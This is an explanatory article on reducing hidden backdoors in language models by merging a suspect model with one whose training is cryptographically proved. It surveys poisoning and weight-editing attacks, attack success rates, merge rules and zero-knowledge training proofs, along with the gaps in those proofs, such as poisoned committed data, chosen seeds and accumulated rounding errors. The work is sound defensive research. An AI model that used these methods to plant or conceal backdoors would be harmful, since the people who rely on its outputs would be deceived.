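# Merging an Unverified Model with One Whose Training Is Cryptographically Proved, to Weaken Hidden Backdoors

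## Backdoors, model merging and proofs of training

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, a particular feature that an attacker chose in advance. The model behaves normally on other inputs, so ordinary testing rarely reveals the backdoor. One proposed remedy is to merge the model with a second one by combining the numbers that make up the two models, in the hope of weakening any backdoor present in only one of them. In a stricter version, the second model must come with a cryptographic proof of how its developer trained it.

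Suppose an insurer wants software that sorts claim letters into "pay" and "investigate". The best candidate is a language model that anyone can download from a public hub. Its publisher supplies some benchmark scores, but nothing that would let the insurer check what data went into the model or whether somebody altered it afterwards. This is the *suspect model*. It may have no backdoor, but the insurer has no way to tell. The insurer also holds a *proved model*, which is noticeably worse at the job but comes with a training proof from its developer. Such proofs are expensive, which limits how much training a developer can prove. If the insurer deploys the suspect model, it risks deploying a backdoor, while the proved model would make more mistakes on real claims. Merging the two models is an attempt to keep most of the suspect model's skill while removing most of the backdoor risk.

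Both models are neural networks, whose behaviour comes from their weights. These are numbers, often billions of them, used to turn an input into an output through multiplication and addition. Training sets the weights. In pre-training, a developer starts with random weights and adjusts them using a very large body of general text. Fine-tuning adjusts them further using a much smaller set of examples for one job, such as labelled claim letters. Fine-tuning costs much less than pre-training, so a few pre-trained models have thousands of fine-tuned descendants. If the insurer's two models both descend from the same checkpoint, or saved set of weights, that checkpoint is their common ancestor. Merging generally depends on having one.

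### How a backdoor gets in

*Here's a Free Lunch* (Arora, He and colleagues, 2024), the first proposal to remove backdoors by merging models, distinguishes two ways of planting one. In data poisoning, the attacker adds the trigger to a fraction of the training examples and changes their labels to the one the attacker wants. For the insurer's model, that could mean taking letters that deserve investigation, adding the phrase "with warm harvest greetings", and marking them "pay". Ordinary training then plants the backdoor, because the phrase is now an excellent predictor of the label. Arora and colleagues point out that an honest person can publish a compromised model simply by training it on a poisoned public dataset.

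The other way to plant a backdoor is to edit the weights of a finished model. The usual method, as *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors* (2026) describes it, is to find the parts of the network that process the trigger and change their weights so that the trigger leads to the attacker's response. According to the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), an editing method called BadEdit needs only about 15 samples, works on models from GPT-2-XL to Llama-2-13B, and leaves a backdoor that survives later fine-tuning. The survey also reports that later fine-tuning overwrites poisoned-data backdoors more easily. One weakness of edited backdoors is that a triggered model may seem to agree at first and then refuse the harmful request. Attackers may soon not need to know how to make the edits. *Can LLMs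 Write Backdoors?* (2026) investigates whether a general-purpose language model can write them from a plain-language instruction, without examples and without running the target model.

The difference between the two routes matters when there is a training proof, because weights trained on poisoned data are still the output of the developer's declared training procedure, while weights edited by hand are not.

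### Measuring a backdoor

*Clean accuracy* is the share of trigger-free test inputs that a backdoored model gets right. The *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. To measure ASR for the insurer, a tester would take letters whose correct label is "investigate", insert the trigger, and count how many the model labels "pay".

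A successful backdoor leaves a model's accuracy on clean inputs unchanged while raising the share of triggered inputs that get the attacker's label. Arora and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model, to judge whether film reviews are positive or negative, and poisoned a fifth of the training data with rare words as triggers. The model classified 92.5% of clean reviews correctly, which would not have raised suspicion on its own, and assigned the attacker's label to 100% of triggered ones.

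Clean models, which have no backdoor, still have an ASR above zero. On the same film reviews, a clean model's ASR ranged from 3.8% to 41.4%, depending on which of five triggers the testers used. Much of this is ordinary error, because a mistake counts as a success if it produces the label the attacker wants. If a clean model wrongly passes 40 out of 1,000 suspicious letters, its ASR is 4% even if the trigger has no effect. With only two labels, every mistake on these inputs counts as a success. On a news-sorting task with four labels, where a mistake can produce a label the attacker doesn't want, the clean model's ASR never rose above 4.0%. On a task of spotting offensive language, where models were less accurate to begin with, it reached 58.3%.

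The trigger can also change what the text means, or at least what it suggests. Inserting one fixed sentence produced the 3.8%. The 41.4% came from the BITE attack, which uses words already associated with the target label, and a clean model has learned that association from unpoisoned data. Arora and colleagues therefore treat the clean model's ASR as an approximate floor for any defence. An ASR of 45% after a merge would be close to that floor for BITE, but alarmingly far above it for the inserted sentence.

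Some triggers are designed to raise the clean model's score. In *Backdoor Vectors*, Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) distinguish *injected* triggers, which are arbitrary patterns such as a white square in the corner of an image, from *inherent* triggers, which an attacker finds by searching for patterns that exploit a weakness already in the pre-trained model. Inherent triggers are a problem for the insurer because the proved model starts from the same pre-trained model, so it may have the same weakness even if it was trained honestly.

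### Merging two models

Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, define merging as combining the parameters of several networks into a single model without additional training. The simplest rule is weight averaging. With n models whose weights are W₁ to Wₙ, the merged weights are

W′ = (W₁ + W₂ + … + Wₙ) / n

where the calculation runs separately for every position in the network: the first weight with the first weight, the second with the second, and so on.

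*Task arithmetic* works with changes instead. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, define a model's task vector τ as its weights after fine-tuning minus its weights before:

τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_ancestor

To merge, one adds up the task vectors, multiplies the sum by a number λ, and puts the result back on top of the ancestor:

θ_merged = θ_ancestor + λ(τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τₙ)

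The number λ is the merge coefficient, which Ilharco and colleagues choose by trying values on held-out data. The coefficient can differ between models, so the insurer could use a larger one for the proved model than for the suspect model.

A model with just two weights is enough to see what these rules do.

| | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Common ancestor | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Suspect model | 1.6 | 1.3 |
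| Proved model | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| Suspect task vector | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Proved task vector | 0.4 | −0.2 |

Averaging the two models gives (1.5, 0.8). Task arithmetic with λ = 0.5 gives the same weights, since 1.0 + 0.5 × (0.6 + 0.4) = 1.5 and 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.8. Averaging two models with a common ancestor is equivalent to task arithmetic with a coefficient of one half. With λ = 1, the result is (2.0, 1.1). The merge then includes the suspect model's whole task vector, and only the proved model's fine-tuning reduces the second weight, because it happened to move that weight the other way. With separate coefficients of 0.25 for the suspect model and 0.75 for the proved one, the merged weights are (1.45, 0.55).

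Now suppose that honest fine-tuning would have left the suspect model's second weight at 0.5, and that the backdoor accounts for the rest. Pawlak and colleagues call this difference the backdoor vector: the weights of a backdoored model minus those of a clean model fine-tuned for the same task. In the example it is (0, 0.8). The suspect model's task vector is then the honest task vector plus the backdoor vector, and the method's basic tradeoff is that the coefficient multiplies both. A coefficient of 0.25 shrinks the backdoor's contribution from 0.8 to 0.2, but it also shrinks the useful contribution to the first weight from 0.6 to 0.15. Subtracting only the backdoor vector would avoid this tradeoff, but the insurer cannot compute that vector because it has no clean twin of the suspect model for comparison. Subtraction does work with the right vector. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2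 on toxic comments, subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model, and cut the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%.

Halving a backdoor's weights does not halve its success rate. When Pawlak and colleagues added a backdoor vector to a clean image model in growing amounts, the attack success rate rose sharply while ordinary accuracy stayed about the same. Merging follows the same curve in reverse, so it may barely weaken the backdoor until the unverified model's coefficient is low enough, and then weaken it a lot.

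Three other merge rules come up often:

- **TIES.** Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, set the small entries of each task vector to zero, pick for each weight the sign with the larger total magnitude, and average only the entries that have that sign.
- **DARE.** Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, zero out a random share p of each task vector's entries and multiply the survivors by 1/(1 − p), as a preparation for some other merge rule.
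- **Fisher merging.** Matena and Raffel (2021), in *Merging Models with Fisher-Weighted Averaging*, use a weighted average in which a model's value for a weight counts for more if its output depends heavily on that weight.

These rules are meant to preserve what each ingredient model can do, and that includes a backdoor. In the two-weight example, the task vectors have opposite signs for the second weight, 0.8 and −0.2. TIES chooses the positive sign and discards the −0.2. With λ = 1, the merged model's second weight is then 1.3, exactly the suspect model's value, so the backdoor keeps its full strength. DARE leaves each entry unchanged on average, because the rescaling makes up for the dropping, so any weakening has to come from the rule that follows it. Fisher merging has a more practical problem, because Matena and Raffel estimate each weight's importance from the data that trained the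 model, and the insurer does not have the suspect model's data.

### Commitments and proofs of training

The proof that comes with the other model uses *commitments*. A commitment is a short value c = Com(m; r) computed from a message m and a random number r. It hides the message, so c reveals nothing about m. It also binds its maker, who cannot later produce a different message that fits the same c.

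Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *zkDL*, use a type called a Pedersen commitment. For two numbers S₁ and S₂ it is

c = hʳ · g₁^S₁ · g₂^S₂

where h, g₁ and g₂ are public elements of a mathematical group in which working back to the exponents is infeasible. The scheme needs whole numbers, so the proved model's weights (1.4, 0.3) could become 14 and 3, and the commitment hʳ · g₁¹⁴ · g₂³. Multiplying two such commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their contents. That is a convenient property for merging, which is mostly addition.

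A *zero-knowledge proof* lets one party, the prover, convince another, the verifier, that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) calls the secret information used to prove the statement the witness; for a trained model, it includes the training data. *ZKBoost* (2026), which applies such proofs to decision-tree models, lists three requirements for a training proof. An honest developer must always be able to produce a valid proof. Anyone who produces a valid proof must know a dataset and a model that the declared algorithm derives from it. The proof must reveal nothing about either beyond the commitments.

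In *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, by Garg, Goel and colleagues, the prover proves that it has a model M matching commitment c_M and a dataset D matching commitment c_D, and that M is the result of training on D with algorithm L. The verifier receives the proof, the two commitments and the specification of L, which includes the number of steps, architecture, learning rate and batch size.

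Training consists of many small steps. Suppose the proved model has weights (1.38, 0.32) just before its last step. The developer runs a batch of claim letters through the network, compares the outputs with the correct labels, and works backwards to find the gradient, which measures how fast the error would grow as each weight increased. If the gradient is (−0.2, 0.2) and the learning rate is 0.1, the developer subtracts a tenth of the gradient from the old weights to get the new weights, (1.40, 0.30).

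In Sun and colleagues' scheme, the developer commits to the letters, the old weights, the gradient and the new weights. The proof shows that the forward pass, the backward pass and the final subtraction were computed correctly on those committed values. Most of this is addition and multiplication, which proof systems handle directly. An operation such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, is harder because it involves a comparison. For these operations, the developer also commits to the binary digits of the inputs, including a digit for the sign. The developer then proves that each digit b is 0 or 1, by showing that b × (b − 1) = 0, and that the output is zero wherever the sign digit marks a negative number. The letters and the weights stay private. Both sides agree on the architecture, the optimiser and the learning rate in advance.

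Each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, and a shared commitment to those weights links the two steps. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents Kaizen, a system in which the developer produces a commitment to the current model after every step, along with one short proof that covers all the training up to that point.

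Merging requires a small change to this arrangement, because the insurer needs the proved model's weights to average them. The developer has to hand over those weights and the random number r. The insurer then recomputes the commitment and checks that it equals c_M, since otherwise the proof could belong to another model. The developer can still keep the training data secret, but this should worry the insurer a little, because the statement that Garg and colleagues formulate holds even for a dataset full of poisoned letters, unless the developer also proves something about what the dataset contains.

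### The proposal and its two questions

Under the proposal, the insurer verifies the proof, confirms that the weights match it, and merges the proved model with the suspect model. The insurer uses a merging coefficient low enough to suppress a backdoor but high enough to keep the skill, then tests the merged model.

There is decent evidence that merging can weaken a backdoor. Arora and colleagues report an average cut in attack success rate (ASR) of about 75%. But the insurer has only two models, and a plain average of them leaves half of the suspect task vector in place. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) tested a backdoor made for merged models and found an ASR of 91.67% after averaging two models, 16.67% with four, and zero only with six or more. The insurer can imitate a larger group by giving the suspect model a smaller coefficient,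 though the merged model loses some skill.

None of these results depended on a training proof. Arora and colleagues took partners from places like public hubs, required no evidence about them, and allowed them to have backdoors of their own, as long as these used different patterns. Merging five backdoored models even worked better than merging one backdoored model with one clean one. Dilution can therefore work with an unproved partner, provided that the partner doesn't have the same backdoor, since averaging two copies of a backdoor vector leaves it unchanged. An insurer who picks a partner from a hub cannot rule out that one attacker published both models, or that both developers used the same poisoned dataset. A training proof is useful to the extent that it makes a shared backdoor less likely. This benefit is an inference from what such proofs establish, and the merging experiments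 did not measure it.

Strictly speaking, none of the proof's assurance carries over to the merged model. The proof covers the weights (1.4, 0.3), but the merged model has the weights (1.5, 0.8), which no training run produced and which do not match the commitment. The insurer can still say that one of the two models has a known history and, with a further proof, that the merge followed the stated formula. Neither fact puts a limit on the ASR. In the two-weight example, the second weight moved from 0.5 in the ancestor to 0.8 in the merged model. The proved model contributed −0.1 to that change, and the suspect model contributed 0.4.

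## Establishing what the clean model's proof covers

A training proof establishes one exact statement, which may cover much less than "proved training" suggests. The insurer should find out what that statement is before running the verifier. A complete statement is that the developer started from these weights, drew these examples in this order, ran this procedure and ended with those weights. Published systems prove most of this for small networks, or parts of it for large ones.

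*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes the chain most fully. Its protocol fixes three values before training: a hash of the starting weights, a commitment to the dataset, and a hash of a manifest that lists the settings. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and nobody can feasibly make two files with the same hash. The developer deposits the three values with a third party, trains the model, and releases the final weights with a proof that connects them to all three. For each link in the chain, the insurer can work out what a dishonest developer could do if it were missing.

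### The starting weights and the data

In the two-weight example, honest fine-tuning starts from the common ancestor, (1.0, 0.5). If the proof did not fix the starting weights, a developer could start from (1.0, 1.3), with a backdoor of 0.8 already in the second weight, and then train on honest letters. Every update would be correct, but the honest letters don't contain the trigger, so training on them would do little to remove the backdoor. The insurer can rule this out by downloading the public checkpoint from its original publisher, hashing it, and comparing the result with the hash in the proof.

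Most proofs for language models involve a second set of starting weights. They cover LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes each large weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, meaning that B has eight columns and A has eight rows, the developer trains only 65,536 numbers, which form the adapter. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the system now called VeriLoRA, which takes random starting values of A and B as an input and does not prove that they are random. So a developer could begin with an adapter that already contains a backdoor. This is easy to check if B starts at zero, as is usual, because BA is then zero and the starting model is identical to the public checkpoint.

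A matching hash identifies the checkpoint, but a fine-tuning proof does not show how its publisher made it. The publisher may have pre-trained it on poisoned text or edited its weights afterwards, and the proof would still be valid. The main English dataset in Akgül and colleagues' experiments has 200,000 instruction-response pairs of up to 2,048 tokens (word fragments) each, or at most about 410 million tokens, while developers pre-train current models on trillions. The proof therefore covers only the last small part of the model's history, and merging cannot dilute a backdoor that both models inherited from the earlier part.

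The developer must also commit to the training data. Otherwise, they could train on poisoned letters and show an auditor clean ones. Akgül and colleagues use a Merkle tree. The developer hashes each example, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and continues until one value, the root, remains. Changing any example changes the root. To show that an example belongs to the dataset, the developer supplies the neighbouring hashes along its path to the root, about 18 of them for a dataset of 200,000 examples.

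Each example's hash also covers a description of its source, its licence and the code that prepared it. The developer writes these descriptions. The commitment prevents anyone from changing them later, but it doesn't ensure that they were true when written.

### The random seeds

Training uses random numbers to set the initial weights and the order of examples. A developer who controls those choices can give poisoned examples more influence than their share of the data would suggest. Suppose 250 of 200,000 examples carry a trigger. With random batches of 64, a triggered example would appear about once every twelve batches on average, but a developer who picks the batches could put one in each.

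Akgül and colleagues offer two kinds of sampling. In the public version, the developer publishes a seed so anyone can recompute which examples belong in each batch. In the private version, the developer proves that every example comes from the committed dataset without revealing which ones it used. Private sampling adds about 6% to the proving time and prevents the insurer from checking the order of the examples. Neither version requires an outsider to choose the seed, so a developer could secretly try thousands of seeds, pick the run with the most useful order, and prove only that one.

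Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, found a much stronger attack of this type. They studied networks whose first layer has fixed random weights, so training adjusts only the output layer. An honest developer draws the first layer from a normal distribution, while the attacker draws it from a distribution with a secret direction hidden in it, then runs the honest training algorithm on honest data. Anyone who knows the direction can change the network's output by altering an input slightly. For everyone else, telling the network from an honest one is as hard as a problem that cryptographers believe to be intractable, even with all the weights and training data.

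A verifier that checked a proof of every training step would accept this network, because the attacker performed every step correctly. Goldwasser and colleagues consider verified training as a defence and conclude that the proof must also cover the randomness. The verifier could supply the random numbers, the developer could prove that it sampled them properly, or several parties could generate them together. The insurer's simplest option would be to wait until the developer has committed to the data and then send it a seed, because a developer who already knew the seed could arrange the dataset to suit it.

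The white-box result, where the examiner sees all the weights, applies to these simple networks and does not automatically extend to a language model with a LoRA adapter. It does show that clean data and correct computation do not always produce a model without a backdoor.

*Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) proves that the finished model is close to the best possible one for the committed data, without using the training history. If the error has a single lowest point and curves upward steeply enough around it, a small gradient guarantees that the weights are near that point, whatever seed the developer used. This works for methods such as logistic regression. A deep network's error has many low points, and the models at some of them may contain a backdoor, so the insurer still needs the history.

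### The code, the updates and the final weights

Without a proof of the training code, a developer could commit to clean letters, then add a few lines of code that insert "with warm harvest greetings" into every tenth letter and change its label to "pay" just before computing the gradient. Inspecting the committed dataset would not reveal the change. In Akgül and colleagues' scheme, the manifest fixes the error function, optimiser, learning-rate schedule, adapter rank and numerical precision, and each step's proof uses those values. When they deliberately changed the learning rate or an optimiser setting during a run, the proof failed immediately.

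The manifest also includes hashes of the data-preparation code, but that code runs before the commitment, so the hashes identify the code without showing that it produced the developer's examples.

The proof next covers the training updates, each linked to the previous one by a shared hash of the weights. If a single step had no proof, the developer could insert a backdoor at that point by editing the weights with a method such as BadEdit. An unbroken chain of proved steps rules this out, which is the clearest benefit of a training proof over a developer's word.

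Checking a sample of steps takes less computation but is much weaker. In an older approach called proof of learning, the developer keeps a log of the training run as evidence instead of producing a cryptographic proof. Sun and colleagues point out that this approach assumes a cheating developer wants to use less computation than an honest one. Someone planting a backdoor may be willing to use more. Akgül and colleagues tested sampling with 200 separate clients training one model, and found that checking 10% of the clients' steps caught problems such as altered learning rates within two rounds more than 99% of the time. But if a developer tampers with only one step, a 10% sample has a 10% chance of including it.

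Even a fully checked chain can allow small errors. The developer must round numbers for the proof, and Akgül and colleagues also approximate some functions, so their verifier accepts an update if each weight is within a stated tolerance of the correct value. The default tolerance for one of the approximations alone is 0.003. If it applies to the weights, as in their formula, a developer could push a weight 0.003 in the wrong direction at every step. Building the backdoor of 0.8 in the two-weight example would then take 267 steps. Akgül and colleagues argue that attacks on the tolerance fail because the proof enforces the limit at each step, but small permitted errors can add up over thousands of steps. An insurer should therefore ask for a limit on the total error. zkDL, by Sun and colleagues, avoids approximating its activation function by computing ReLU exactly on rounded numbers.

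The last link is the hash of the final weights, which stops the developer from proving one model and delivering another. The insurer needs to check it against the exact file it will merge, because a copy rounded to a smaller number format has different weights. Akgül and colleagues define this hash in two ways. The insurer should insist on the first, a hash of the weights themselves, because it can recompute that hash. The second combines the previous hash with a hash of the latest update, so the insurer could recompute it only with a record of every update.

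### How much of the chain each system proves

Two of the systems prove training for every weight, but only in networks with about 10 million weights. Kaizen, the system in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, has results for VGG-11, an image-recognition network.

Sun and colleagues tested zkDL on a plain network with eight hidden layers of 1,024 units, using CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Their method could also handle the convolutional layers common in image networks, but they did not test any. The protocol has no steps for showing how the developer chose the batches or the initial weights, so an insurer would have to add them.

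zkDL is fast because it does not prove the steps in order. The commitments already fix the values on both sides of each calculation, so the developer can stack similar calculations from different layers and steps and prove them together. Proving everything in sequence took 49 seconds per step, and stacking the layers within a step reduced that to 6.2 seconds. Stacking 16 or more steps brought it down to about 0.85 seconds.

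Liao and colleagues ran VeriLoRA on much larger models, six Llama and OPT language models with 3 billion to 13 billion parameters, and published their code. For each training step, the developer proves the forward pass, the backward pass and the adapter's update. The protocol samples a batch from the training set but doesn't prove where the batch came from, and it includes no commitment to the whole dataset. It produces separate proofs for the steps and doesn't compress them into one. The reported measurements are for a batch of one text.

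The design that Akgül and colleagues describe covers all six links for LoRA fine-tuning. They report compressing the step proofs into a single proof of about 4 megabytes that takes 0.18 seconds to check. The rounding and approximations raised their models' perplexity, the standard measure of error in predicting text, by 2% to 3%. They do not name the language model they fine-tuned, give its size or link to any code, so nobody outside the group can tell what their timings refer to. The insurer should treat the results as provisional, though the design is a good checklist.

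ZKPROV is a different kind of system, despite a similar vocabulary. Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025), in *ZKPROV*, want to show that a model came from an approved dataset without the expense of proving its training. An authority, such as a hospital, signs a description of the dataset. The developer fine-tunes a model and calculates how much each layer's weights changed, ΔW. It then derives a list of numbers v from the random values behind its commitments to the signature and the description, and multiplies the two lists together entry by entry to get a single sum:

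B = ⟨ΔW, v⟩

The proof shows that the signature is genuine, that ΔW is the difference between the two sets of weights, and that B is the correct sum. Another part of the proof ties it to one question and answer.

None of this requires the developer to have used the dataset. Suppose v is (3, 5). The proved model's task vector, (0.4, −0.2), gives B = 1.2 − 1.0 = 0.2. A developer who trained on different data and got (0.6, 0.8) would calculate B = 1.8 + 4.0 = 5.8. Both sums are correct, so both proofs would pass. Namazi and colleagues say that a valid proof implies that the approved data influenced the model. But their formal definition of a forgery covers only the use of a description that the authority never signed, so it does not cover a developer who has a genuine signature but trained on a different dataset.

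Namazi and colleagues implemented this protocol with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which they fine-tuned on 800 biomedical questions. For the insurer, the result is a signed statement about a dataset, along with a commitment to some weights.

### What the proofs cost

The reported proving overhead is for one training step, so the total for a full run depends on the number of steps. The table assumes 10,000 steps throughout.

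| System | Model and batch | Proving one step | Proving 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | VGG-11, 10 million parameters, 16 images | 15 minutes | 104 days |
| zkDL | Plain network, 10 million parameters, 64 images | 0.86 seconds | 2.4 hours |
| VeriLoRA | Language models, 3–13 billion parameters, 1 text | 278–803 seconds | 32–93 days |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | Unnamed language model, 64 texts | 16.8–31.2 seconds | 47–87 hours |

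Kaizen's figure of 2,500 hours is 15 minutes per step multiplied by 10,000 steps. The networks in the first two rows have about the same number of parameters, yet Kaizen takes roughly a thousand times longer. Some of the difference probably comes from the type of network, since VGG-11 uses each weight many times per image. Kaizen also does extra work to produce a single proof that stays short however long the run is. With zkDL, checking takes about 0.19 seconds per step even in the most compressed setting, so the insurer would spend about half an hour checking 10,000 steps.

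The VeriLoRA figures combine two times that Liao and colleagues report separately. Generating the proof takes 122 to 249 seconds, and making the commitments takes another 156 to 554. The commitments for one step occupy 136 to 233 megabytes. For 10,000 steps, the developer would have to store or send 1.4 to 2.3 terabytes, and the insurer would need 5 to 10 hours to check the proofs. The proofs would cover only 10,000 texts, because each step uses one.

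Akgül and colleagues report 16.8 seconds per step for adapters of rank 8 and 31.2 seconds for rank 16, on a server with two to four large GPUs. With 64 texts in a batch, the rank 8 figure works out to about 0.26 seconds per text. VeriLoRA, on one GPU, needs 278 seconds per text for its smallest model, about a thousand times as long. Much of the gap might be because Akgül and colleagues used a much smaller language model. Another possible explanation is that their formula for the amount of computation includes the adapter's weights and the attention calculations but omits multiplying the inputs by the frozen matrices, which every step also requires. LoRA reduces the number of weights that change, but the developer still has to prove a calculation that runs through the whole model.

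Akgül and colleagues also report inconsistent run lengths. Their figure for combining the proofs from an epoch, or one pass through the data, assumes 10,000 steps, but one pass through 200,000 pairs in batches of 64 takes 3,125. The step times may still be right, but the 47 to 87 hours in the table should count as an optimistic estimate until someone reproduces them.

Many useful fine-tuning jobs are shorter than 10,000 steps. For example, three passes over 10,000 labelled claim letters in batches of 64 take about 470 steps. The proof would take between two and four hours at Akgül and colleagues' rates. It would take about 96 days at VeriLoRA's rate for its smallest model, if the letters were processed one at a time.

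ZKPROV doesn't prove any training steps, so it has no proving time per step. Namazi and colleagues report that producing a proof takes 0.8 to 1.5 seconds on a laptop, but their comparison with other systems lists 122 seconds for ZKPROV. Their timings for 8, 16 and 32 layers also match those for one, two and three datasets to the hundredth of a millisecond. At least one set of numbers is probably a mistake.

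### Poisoned data under a valid proof

Suppose the developer starts from a public checkpoint, commits to its data, accepts the insurer's seed, and proves each training step exactly. If some of the committed letters are poisoned, correct training still produces a backdoor, and the proof is still valid.

An attacker needs few poisoned documents to plant a backdoor. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published a joint study by Souly, Rando and colleagues, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They pre-trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on text that included documents in which a trigger phrase came just before gibberish. At every model size, 250 of these documents were enough to plant the backdoor, while 100 were not reliably enough. The number needed stayed roughly the same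 even though the largest model read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the training text.

Making a model produce gibberish is easier than making it approve particular claims, and the pre-training experiments stopped at 13 billion parameters. But when Souly and colleagues used fine-tuning to plant a backdoor that made models comply with harmful requests, the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data.

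This makes it hard to vouch for a dataset by checking only part of it. If 250 of 200,000 examples are poisoned, an auditor who reads a random 1,000 has about a 29% chance of seeing none of them. If the same 250 were in a pre-training dataset of 100 million documents, that chance would be over 99%. An auditor who does see one may not recognise it if the trigger is an ordinary phrase.

Proofs about a dataset's contents help only if they prove the right property. Akgül and colleagues' method lets a developer prove that its training data stayed within quotas for categories such as medical or financial text. The strictest quota in their experiments allows 300 items per epoch, which would fit all 250 poisoned documents. The developer also assigns the categories. An authority's signature, as in ZKPROV, is only as reliable as the inspection behind it, and Namazi and colleagues assume that the authority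 is honest.

The commitment still has some value against poisoning. A developer that poisons committed data can't later remove the evidence from the dataset. If the insurer's contract lets an investigator open the commitment after an incident, the investigator can search the training examples for the suspicious phrase. This may deter a developer that expects to stay in business, but it can't stop an honest developer from unknowingly using a poisoned public dataset.

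For each type of proof, the table gives the strongest statement the insurer can make about a proved model after checking that proof. None of these statements rules out a backdoor.

| Type of proof | Strongest statement about the proved model | How a backdoor could still get in |
|---|---|---|
| Spot checks of training steps | The developer carried out the sampled steps correctly. | An edit during any other step |
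| Signed dataset description, as in ZKPROV | An authority signed this description, and the developer committed to these weight changes. | Training on other data, or editing the weights |
| Proofs of adapter updates, as in VeriLoRA | Each proved update follows from the texts used in that step. | Poisoned texts, a backdoored starting adapter or a backdoored checkpoint |
| Full fine-tuning chain, as in Verifiable Fine-Tuning | Fine-tuning this public checkpoint on the committed examples, with the declared settings, gives these weights within the stated tolerance. | Poisoned examples, a backdoored checkpoint, a hand-picked seed or accumulated rounding errors |
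| Training proof for a whole network, as in Kaizen and zkDL | The declared procedure, run on the committed data, turns the initial weights into these weights. | Poisoned data, or initial weights and seeds that the developer chose |
| Proof of closeness to the optimum, as in Tan and colleagues | These weights are close to the best ones for the committed data; this applies only to simple models. | Poisoned data |
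| Whole-network proof with a random start and seeds from outside | Correct training on the committed data, from a start that the developer did not choose, gives these weights. | Poisoned data |

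## Checking whether the two models can be merged

Averaging combines the weights at the same position in each model, which makes sense only if those weights have the same function. They usually do when both models were fine-tuned from the same checkpoint. Weights in networks from separate training runs almost never match this way, so averaging two good models can produce a useless one.

The insurer also needs to know what the two models inherited from a common ancestor, because they can merge perfectly and still share a backdoor.

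### Why separately trained networks do not line up

A network has layers of hidden units between its input and its output. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its incoming weights, adds up the products, applies a function such as ReLU, and passes the result on through its outgoing weights. The order of the units within a layer is arbitrary, because swapping two units along with their incoming and outgoing weights doesn't change what the network computes.

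Take a network with one input and two hidden units, with incoming weights (2, −2) and outgoing weights (1, −1). For an input of 3, the first unit produces ReLU(6) = 6 and the second produces ReLU(−6) = 0, so the output is 6. For an input of −3, the output is −6, so the network doubles its input. Swapping the hidden units gives incoming weights (−2, 2) and outgoing weights (−1, 1), and the network still doubles its input. But averaging the weights of the two networks makes every weight zero, so the merged network always outputs zero.

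For a whole layer, the swap is a permutation matrix P, which reorders a list of numbers. If W₁ holds the layer's incoming weights and W₂ its outgoing weights, the reordered network has

W₁′ = PW₁ and W₂′ = W₂Pᵀ

Since PᵀP is the identity matrix, the second reordering undoes the first. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) calculated in *Git Re-Basin* that a plain network with three layers of 512 units has about 10^3498 equivalent orderings, and that the image network ResNet-50 has about 10^55109. The random seed determines which ordering a training run reaches. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights too little to reorder the units, so models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint tend to share its ordering.

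### Linear mode connectivity

To find out whether two models line up, researchers measure the error of the models on the straight line between them. With merge coefficient a for the suspect model, the points on that line are

θ(a) = aθ_suspect + (1 − a)θ_proved, for a between 0 and 1

The barrier is the largest amount by which the error at θ(a) exceeds the corresponding weighted average of the two models' errors, aE(θ_suspect) + (1 − a)E(θ_proved). Two models have *linear mode connectivity* if the barrier between them is close to zero.

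The standard experiment is from *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019). They made two copies of each of several image networks, trained both copies on the same data in different random orders, and measured the error at 30 points on the straight line between the two sets of trained weights. They counted the two models as connected if the error rose by less than two percentage points along that line. When they made the copies before any training, so that both started from the same random weights, only the smallest network, a handwriting recogniser, produced connected models. For all the others, the error between the two models rose to the level of random guessing.

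Copies stayed connected if they separated after about 3% of training for ResNet-20, and after about 20% for the larger ResNet-50 on the ImageNet photo collection. To check whether this was only because later copies had less time to drift apart, Frankle and colleagues repeated the test on two of the smaller networks with full-length training after the split, and the results were almost the same. A common ancestor therefore has to be a trained checkpoint, not just shared random starting weights.

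Language models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model diverge only after pre-training, so by this reasoning they should be connected, and they usually are. When Arora and colleagues averaged each of their five backdoored BERT models with a clean one, the merged models classified 92.7% to 93.1% of clean film reviews correctly, slightly more than the backdoored models did alone. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports that some models on the line between a pre-trained language model and its instruction-tuned version are more accurate than either, in some cases by over four percentage points.

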